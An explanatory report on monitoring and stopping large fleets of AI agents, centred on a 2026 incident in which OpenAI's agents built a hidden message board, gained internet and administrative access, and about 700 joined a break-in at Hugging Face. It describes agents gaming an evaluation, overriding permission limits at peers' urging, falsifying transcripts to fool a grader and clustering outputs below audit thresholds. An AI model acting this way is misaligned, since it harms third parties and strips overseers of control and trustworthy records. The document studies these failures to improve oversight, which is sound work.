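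The stakes can also rise as the steps add up. An agent might gain a series of low-stakes permissions, each easy to take back, until it can do something high-stakes, such as deleting the organisation's backups. Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes such cases, since it requires that AI systems can't quickly take control of resources or corrupt their own training. An organisation that relies on the argument therefore has to keep checking that its AI systems still meet this requirement.

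Retraining may also teach a model to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the harm. Wang and colleagues saw a first sign of this when their models' answers began to cluster just below the audit threshold. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company modified the classifier it built to monitor its models during reinforcement learning so that training would not give the models an incentive to evade it.

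One reader who reviewed Christiano's essay is more optimistic. He or she thinks existing techniques are good enough for the low-stakes problem, and that the remaining danger comes mostly from deceptive systems that do something abrupt and irreversible. This seems plausible for work that people can judge well, but less so for safety research, where even experts may take years to find out that a result was poor.

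### Linking sessions and protecting privacy

Finding slow harm requires connecting records that the system would otherwise treat separately. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic began doing this after it released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a reviewer can tell which only from the pattern over many requests.

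In Anthropic's system, a model first summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites individual interactions so that a person can check its conclusion against the originals. When staff compared individual summaries with the originals, they found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. Reports on overall patterns were harder to test, though reviewers found them very reliable in practice. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

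Summaries work well for harm that is recognisable once someone sees the pattern, such as a click farm. They probably work much less well for a shift of 0.05 per step, because a model that shortens a long record to a few hundred tokens is likely to omit the small irregularities that matter. For such shifts, it would be better to calculate the scores from the full record and pass them on with the summary.

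Linking also means building a profile of what someone does over weeks or months. Sumers and colleagues mention privacy as one reason not to have people read traffic that no system has flagged. They give the summaries the same access restrictions as the original conversations, and only Anthropic's safeguards team uses the system. These restrictions limit who can see the profile but don't prevent it from being created.

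An organisation could better protect users' privacy by keeping only a running CUSUM total for each user and deleting the text. The total is a single number and reveals very little, but without the text nobody can check whether an alarm is false. If a user's agent takes 50 actions a day, a shift of 0.05 would take about 98 days to raise an alarm. If the organisation deletes its logs after 30 days, more than two-thirds of the evidence will be gone by then.

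Grouping records by what the agents changed may be less intrusive than grouping them by person. For example, all changes to a company's backup system can go into one record, whoever asked for them. This record contains little about anyone's private life, and it brings together steps that cooperating agents have divided among themselves. It would miss an agent that spreads its harm over many systems, so the organisation would need several groupings. The extra tests add little delay. With ten groupings instead of one, each test can have only a tenth as many false alarms, which raises the time to find a shift of 0.05 from about 4,900 steps to 6,700.

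An organisation can only group the records it has. The IAEA used to focus on nuclear material at the sites countries had declared. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered elsewhere in some countries, it began to consider each country's nuclear activities as a whole. A company that links every session on its main agent platform may similarly miss agents that its staff run on their own laptops or through a supplier.

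## When parallel agents communicate: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Overseers usually treat agents that run in parallel as independent. The assumption is natural because each agent has its own task, sandbox and record, and OpenAI intends most of its agents to stay isolated from one another during training and testing. It also saves computing power. If the number of agents grows tenfold, a monitor that reads one record at a time needs ten times as much computing power, while one that compares every pair of records needs a hundred times as much.

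In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What communication changes

Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making any particular one. With 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that one of them makes all three is about one in 830,000. If the agents share what they find, only one agent needs to make each discovery, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 34%. Testing agents one at a time would give almost no warning of this risk.

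A joint plan is also hard to recognise from a single agent's record, because the request, the work and the use of the result may each be in a different agent's record. If auditors have a random 30% of the records, they have both sides of only 9% of exchanges between two agents (0.3 × 0.3) and all the records for 2.7% of jobs that pass through three agents. With 0.01% of the records, they would have both sides of one exchange in 100 million.

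### From a missing file to a break-in

The communication began during ordinary training, two months before the attack. On May 12, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. It left the note in a service that OpenAI's agents shared for downloading software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

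By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, partly thanks to information from the board. A month later they took administrative control of the service. On July 4 their heavy use crashed the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board.

On July 7, OpenAI resumed its security evaluations and began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. The next day, agents stuck on their tasks found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service.

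The most detailed account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

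Most of this activity was about cheating on the test. The agents also organised themselves. On July 9, one agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with the newcomer.

On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used the credentials to get into the company's production systems. Within hours, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%, which would be very unlikely if each agent had decided independently. About 700 took part in total. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest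 on July 13. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face documented about 17,600 actions.

Messages from other agents could override an agent's own doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if it now had permission. METR quotes a different agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. At most six considered telling a person, and none did.

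### What OpenAI recorded, monitored and noticed

OpenAI had most of the evidence while the incident was happening. It recorded the agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages were on its own servers. Agents often wrote openly that their actions were outside their task. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read such reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

Its staff still noticed parts of the problem, as the technical report shows:

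| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| June 27 | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
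| July 5 | After the outage, responders found that agents had taken administrative control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

People saw important evidence three times before the attack, though more coverage would also have helped. The June 27 alert is the most striking case because responders knew about the board and its connection to the test two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the models' or the employees' reasoning. The staff may have let the test continue because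 an alarm about hacking looked normal during a hacking test.

The responders also missed an advantage that communication gives overseers. Any agent that used the message board could have led investigators to all the others, whereas isolated agents have to be caught one by one. Catching one copy of a model provides useful evidence about the other copies even without a message board, and here the copies had also left a written record of their cooperation.

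Hugging Face discovered the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

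### Why the first fix did not last

OpenAI's rebuild kept the agents off the internet for about two days. The security team had treated the problem mainly as a break-in. It removed the shared credentials, blocked the routes that agents had used to gain control, and restricted the requests they could make. But agents could still leave something in the service for other agents to read, and the service could still reach the internet, so new flaws were enough to restore the agents' communication and internet access.

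Erasing the board also did not change the models. During the weeks when agents had the board and internet access, OpenAI had trained the model that was mainly responsible, and it found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The test still contained impossible tasks, so agents had the same reasons as before to look for help.

Agents can cooperate without running at the same time. On July 19, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrative control. Stopping every earlier agent would not have prevented this, so an organisation also has to check what agents left in shared systems before it starts new ones.

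### What it cost to investigate

METR's investigation is a rare measurement of what it costs to audit many agents closely. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' trajectories. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. The total includes experiments and analysis of the message board, so a routine audit might be cheaper. It excludes the investigators' pay, their work on the report outside OpenAI, and the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed.

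Each investigator had to cover an average of 72 transcripts per day on site, which left less than seven minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Many transcripts contained several million tokens, and a person reading at ordinary speed would need about 53 hours to read one million. Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, reading all of them would have taken about 34 years of full-time work.

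Examining one such transcript from every agent in the running example, at $300 each, would cost $3 million. Examining a random 1% of those transcripts would cost $30,000, but the sample would contain both sides of just one exchange in 10,000.

METR's experience shows how much reviewers can miss when they have an incomplete set of transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. At that stage, METR was very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, and it had mistaken part of the leading coordinator's name for a phase of a project. It could reconstruct the large joint projects only after OpenAI provided a nearly complete set in mid-August, which let METR match the agents that wrote messages with those that read them.

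To test whether the new set was complete, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and searched for the agent behind each. It found the agent for 99 of them. With one failure in 100, up to about 5% of messages could plausibly have come from agents missing from the set.

The investigators could cover this much material only by handing most of the reading to AI agents, mainly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. When one of the agents under investigation disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine one, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

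METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but there was far too little time. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". Another problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol was analyzing an attack it had taken part in, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but could not rule this out. A model from another developer might have shared fewer of the attackers' blind spots, though this would need testing.

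### When agents alter their own records

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the record did not match what their commands had done. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive an automated grader that they expected to read their transcripts, and METR found little evidence that they were trying to deceive people.

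An early search for deception missed all of these changes, and METR found them only during its third visit. Its later search also missed some, and subtle changes would be the hardest to find, so the true share is probably higher.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. But METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

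False records reduce what any audit of logs can find:

effective recall = recall on accurate records × (1 − share of harmful actions with false records)

If auditors recognise 80% of harmful actions in accurate records, but agents have hidden half of the harmful actions, effective recall is 40%. The 7% figure is a poor estimate of the hidden share, because an agent trying to conceal harm would falsify the entries that record it. A transcript could therefore be 99.9% accurate and still be useless to an auditor. Clean audits can put an upper limit only on the harm that agents have left in the record.

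A more ordinary weakness is that most of the transcripts seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its computing environment had reset. METR estimates that the full set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Financial auditors count an item they cannot examine as a failure, and by that standard most of these transcripts would fail.

Some of the evidence was more reliable. METR found no case where agents managed to change earlier entries in the transcripts it received, and no sign that they had manipulated their written reasoning to fool the grader. That reasoning often revealed what they were trying to do.

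An organisation can make falsification harder by keeping a second record, such as network traffic, on a separate system and comparing the two records. Agents must not be able to reach that system either. By July 19, the agents in this incident had gained administrator access to a wider part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and had read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

### How far the case generalises

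The attack was probably exceptional. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were less likely to refuse hacking tasks and ran without the usual safety classifiers, because the test was meant to measure their full hacking ability. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Many agents also had far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can use.

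Impossible tasks seem to have been especially important. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Each of these was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of circumstances. In its later experiments, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the same instructions and software as customers' models.

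That is a very large improvement, but it may not be enough for a large fleet, where a single agent can start a message board for everyone. If one agent in 1,000 would start a board, a run with 10,000 agents would almost certainly have one. If that rate fell a hundredfold, the chance of a board would still be about 10% per run, or about 50% over seven runs.

The communication also began under much more ordinary conditions than the attack, when an agent looking for a missing file left the first note. Missing files, broken links and services shared by many agents are common in office work. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became much more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model.

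Organisations that use agents for everyday work should therefore probably worry more about unauthorised communication than about a repeat of this attack. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found. OpenAI at first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later as a result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

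### Would the newer safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says the monitoring system it deployed after the incident would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every trajectory OpenAI tested.

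The evidence has some weaknesses. OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' recall on this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident favours them. OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the system would have raised in the meantime. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. The June 27 alert reached people, but they let the test continue. OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules for when staff must pause a run.

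Monitoring agents one at a time could have worked here because many of them did plainly wrong things. If every agent's contribution looked harmless, it would work much less well, and overseers would need to look at the places where agents can leave things for each other. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 195 hours, or a little more than a working day for the 20 reviewers in the running example. Understanding them would take longer because they were often cryptic, and the reviewers would first have to know that the board existed.

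## How fast harm can happen and what slowing the agents costs

Even after a monitor detects something wrong, the agents keep running until somebody stops them. The number of actions they can take in the meantime is:

actions before a stop = agents × actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

OpenAI's August 2026 targets allow 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm before they pause the activity. If the pause is instant, 1,000 agents that each take one action a minute can take up to 60,000 actions in that hour. The 10,000 agents in the running example take about 417,000 actions an hour, or about 6,900 a minute.

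The true number could be much higher, because OpenAI counts the first 30 minutes from when its monitoring surfaces the activity, not from when the activity starts. If a pattern takes a day to become visible, the agents in the example take another 10 million actions before the 30 minutes begin.

The formula also includes every action by every agent. If only one agent is misbehaving, that agent takes about 42 actions in the hour. But copies of a model can misbehave at the same time, as hundreds did in the July incident.

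OpenAI's deadline helps most by shortening the time people take to decide. In June, responders saw a real warning and let the test continue. Under the new rule, staff who are unsure have to pause the agents rather than let them keep running. The rule still depends on people responding to a page at any hour.

An automatic pause would avoid this, and the agents could wait while people investigate. It is worthwhile if:

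chance the alarm is true × damage per minute > cost per minute of idle agents

Suppose one alarm in 420 is true, as with the example monitor, and an idle agent costs 10 cents a minute. Pausing the suspected agent makes sense if a true alarm would mean more than $42 of damage a minute. Pausing all 10,000 agents makes sense only if the damage would exceed $420,000 a minute. An organisation could therefore pause the suspected agent automatically and have people decide whether to pause the others.

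### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff could not stop a faulty trading program in time. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the incident in detail. Knight settled for a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

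Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the part of the old code that stopped it once an order was complete. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When trading opened, orders meant for the new code started the old code on the eighth server, and it kept sending orders to exchanges.

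The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute but only about $115 a trade, so a reviewer looking at single trades might have found nothing alarming.

Knight had early warnings. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop trading, and it fell behind when volume was high.

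Knight's staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the router. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old code on those servers too.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in shares it had bought or sold short. At the average rate these positions grew, an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the router in less than a second. If a person had disconnected it after five minutes, about a ninth of the trades would already have gone through, causing perhaps $50 million of the loss.

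Knight checked orders before they reached the router, and the 212 orders were fine, but it had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. An organisation that approves an agent's task but not its actions has the same gap, especially if the agent can pass work to many other agents.

AI agents are much slower than Knight's router. The fleet in the running example would need almost ten hours to take 4 million actions. But one agent action can do far more damage than a $115 trade. Knight could also measure its exposure in dollars, and nobody has an equally simple measure for leaked files or weakened security.

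### Checking before an action or after it

A blocking check makes the agent wait for approval, while a delayed check lets the action happen and examines it later:

| | Blocking check | Delayed check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for the agent | Every checked action waits | None |
| Harm before a stop | None, if the check catches it | Continues until somebody detects and stops it |
| Main cost | Idle agents and quick decisions by reviewers | Repairs and investigations |
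| Best suited to | Harm that nobody can undo | Harm that is easy to undo |

Each agent in the running example acts about once every 86 seconds, so a two-second automatic check on every action slows it by only about 2%. If 1% of actions need human approval and each answer takes an hour, an agent waits ten hours for every 1,000 actions. A day's work then takes 34 hours, and output falls by about 29%.

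Whether a blocking check is worth that delay depends on how much damage would be permanent:

value of checking first = chance of harm × recall × damage prevented − cost of checking and waiting

Suppose one deletion in 10,000 is harmful and would cost $1 million, and a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. Checking each deletion before it runs prevents $50 of damage per deletion on average, which justifies a check that costs $10. If a backup reduces the damage to $10,000, the same check prevents only 50 cents. Checking afterward is then the better choice, as long as the reviewer finds the harmful deletion before the backup expires.

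Actions that are easy to undo one at a time may be hard to undo in bulk. Knight could have offset a single mistaken purchase with a sale at nearly the same price. But the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

A compromise is to let the agent keep working but delay the effect of its action. An email system could hold an agent's outgoing messages for an hour, so that staff who meet OpenAI's two 30-minute targets could still cancel them. This works well for messages and payments, but not when the agent needs the result before it can continue.

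### Matching the agents to the reviewers

An organisation whose reviewers can't keep up can change any part of the exposure formula, but some changes cost much more output than others:

| Change to the running example | Actions before a stop | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 417,000 | None |
| 1,000 agents instead of 10,000 | 42,000 | 90% |
| At most one action per agent every ten minutes | 60,000 | 86% |
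| Automatic pause after one minute instead of 60 | 6,900 | Only during false alarms |

Stopping agents faster looks like the best option by far. If the monitor flags 1,000 actions a day and each flag pauses one agent for an hour, the fleet loses about 0.4% of its working time. But an automatic pause can only stop actions the monitor detects, so the fleet also needs other limits.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions reduces the time term to zero for those actions, because none happens until a person decides. Reviewers then check only the cases where a mistake would be permanent. But the organisation may misclassify an action or miss a series of reversible steps that together do permanent harm. The reviewer may also approve something dangerous, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

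A rate limit caps the number of actions per minute. Setting it just above the normal rate barely reduces output and still stops a sudden burst like Knight's. Many agents can each stay within their own limit and still take a large number of actions together, so an organisation also needs a limit for the whole fleet, such as 100 deletions an hour. Rate limits don't prevent a single disastrous action, and a count of actions can understate the damage when one command can delete a million files.

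Narrower permissions leave the number of actions unchanged but reduce the damage each can do, which the exposure formula does not include:

damage before a stop = actions before a stop × harmful share × average damage per harmful action

After the July incident, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which give a system access even when it doesn't need it. It also designed its network so that one compromised service would not be enough to give an agent unauthorised internet access. Permissions tend to grow again because agents need access to do useful work. Permission limits also don't cover access that an agent finds for itself, like the exposed credentials in the July attack.

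Running fewer instances is simple. It reduces exposure and output by the same proportion, and it reduces the reviewers' work. The benefit disappears if the remaining agents work faster, or if staff who can no longer get an agent start using one that nobody monitors.

Staged release keeps the number of agents small while a model is new and its faults are least known, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. If an organisation starts with 100 agents for a week and they take 700,000 actions, a fault that appears once in 100,000 actions would show up about seven times. One that appears once in 10 million would have only about a 7% chance of showing up, even though it would happen about once a day in the full fleet. A small trial also reveals little about problems that need many agents, such as those that arise on a shared message board.

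Knight had also used a staged release, installing the new code on a few servers at a time over several days. The stages could not reveal the missed server, because the fault appeared only when that server received the relevant orders from a new trading program, which began on August 1.

### How many agents 1,000 reviews can support

If people must approve some share of actions, the largest fleet they can support is:

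agents = reviews per day ÷ (actions per agent per day × share needing approval)

At 1,000 actions a day, an agent with a 1% approval rate needs ten approvals. Staff who can do 1,000 reviews a day can therefore support 100 agents:

| Share of actions needing approval | Agents that 1,000 reviews a day can support |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 3,300 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 |

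The 0.03% row uses the share of Codex actions in OpenAI's snapshot that ended with a question to the user. In practice the numbers of agents should be lower, because long queues build up when reviewers are busy all the time. Keeping a fifth of their time free reduces the 100 agents to 80.

An organisation with 10,000 agents would have to shut down 99% of them to fit a 1% approval rule. With automatic monitoring, it would run only about 17% fewer agents, assuming a fixed supply of computing power and the roughly 20% overhead that OpenAI estimates. This makes AI reviewers very attractive even to a company that knows their weaknesses.

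### Why companies may deploy work they have not checked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human capacity to check AI work, more than intelligence, will limit economic growth. Their model compares two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ computing power

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ reviewers' experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether work was done well. A company automates a task when automation costs less than paying a person, and checks the result only when it can afford to. More computing power makes more tasks worth automating but does not help people check them faster. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

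A company may save money by leaving such work unchecked, because it pays the full cost of checking but only part of the cost of any harm. Suppose extra review costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of damage, of which the company would have to pay 20%. The review saves the company only $600,000, so the company loses $400,000 by adding it, even though society would gain $2 million. If the law made the company pay more than a third of the damage, the review would be worthwhile for it too. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and mandatory insurance.

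They also propose limiting deployment to a fixed risk budget:

agents ≤ allowed harm ÷ (misaligned share × unverified share)

For example, if 1% of all work is misaligned and 90% of all work goes unverified, then 0.9% is both misaligned and unverified. With 10,000 agents, that equals the output of 90 agents. A company that allows only half that amount has to run 5,000 agents instead, or verify 55% of the work rather than 10%. A limit like this is sensible, but nobody can measure the misaligned share very accurately, and the limit treats a wrong price and a deleted database as equally harmful.

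Other economists disagree about how important human checking will be. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Restrepo as modeling an economy in which AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, so growth follows computing power and people are no longer essential. They reply that without human checks, much of this output would only look valuable. Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn, partly because they lack a clear measure of success. Gains that small would give companies less reason to rush, but the estimate predates the agents of 2026.

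A more direct objection is to Catalini and colleagues' assumption that using AI to check AI greatly increases hidden errors because both systems have the same blind spots. Studies have found shared errors, but in Anthropic's experiment the classifier still caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If AI reviewers do that well on other tasks, the cost of checking will fall along with the cost of doing the work. This is much less likely for the tasks that worry Catalini and colleagues most, where good answers take years to recognise.

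Companies also sometimes slow down when no law requires it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. It had strong reasons of its own to act, since its agents had just broken into another company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the July attack at $4 million to $15 million.

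It is less clear that companies would do this before an incident, or for long. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic weakened an earlier commitment to pause development. After OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases but "neither is stopping". A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that companies and countries need tools to coordinate their pace.

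According to MIT Sloan, the business school where he works, Catalini thinks rules that allowed AI only to assist people would not last under competition. He would rather build monitoring into the way companies use AI and bring people back in when necessary.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

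Article 14 sets no limit on how many agents one person may oversee or how many cases they may review in a day, and no deadline for responding. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two people separately confirm a match made by certain systems that identify people from features such as their faces, with some exceptions for police and border control. But it requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and a regulator could argue that one person watching 10,000 agents does not meet this standard. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give their overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which could also be grounds for requiring enough staff.

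These duties do not apply yet. The EU delayed them in an amending law published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they will apply from August 2, 2028.

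Many agents may never fall under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use is in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that only writes a company's software would probably not qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work mostly without people.

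Regulators may also find it hard to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but would need something like planted test cases to find out whether anyone would press it in time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on the companies that supply AI systems and so not doing enough to address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still approve too much when tired and overseeing 500 agents.

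The trading rule that Knight broke is much more specific. It requires American brokers to have controls designed to block orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year. A similar rule for AI agents could require a tested automatic limit on deletions or payments. An inspector could check such a limit far more easily than whether a person was paying attention.

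In August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A kill switch can shorten the time it takes to stop agents, but someone still has to detect the problem and decide to use the switch.

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants an agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20. A proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

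Incident reports could help other companies set their own limits, and independent checks could measure how long a company takes to stop its agents. Countries have not yet agreed to the proposal, and they could accept the principle without agreeing on what control means for 10,000 agents. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.
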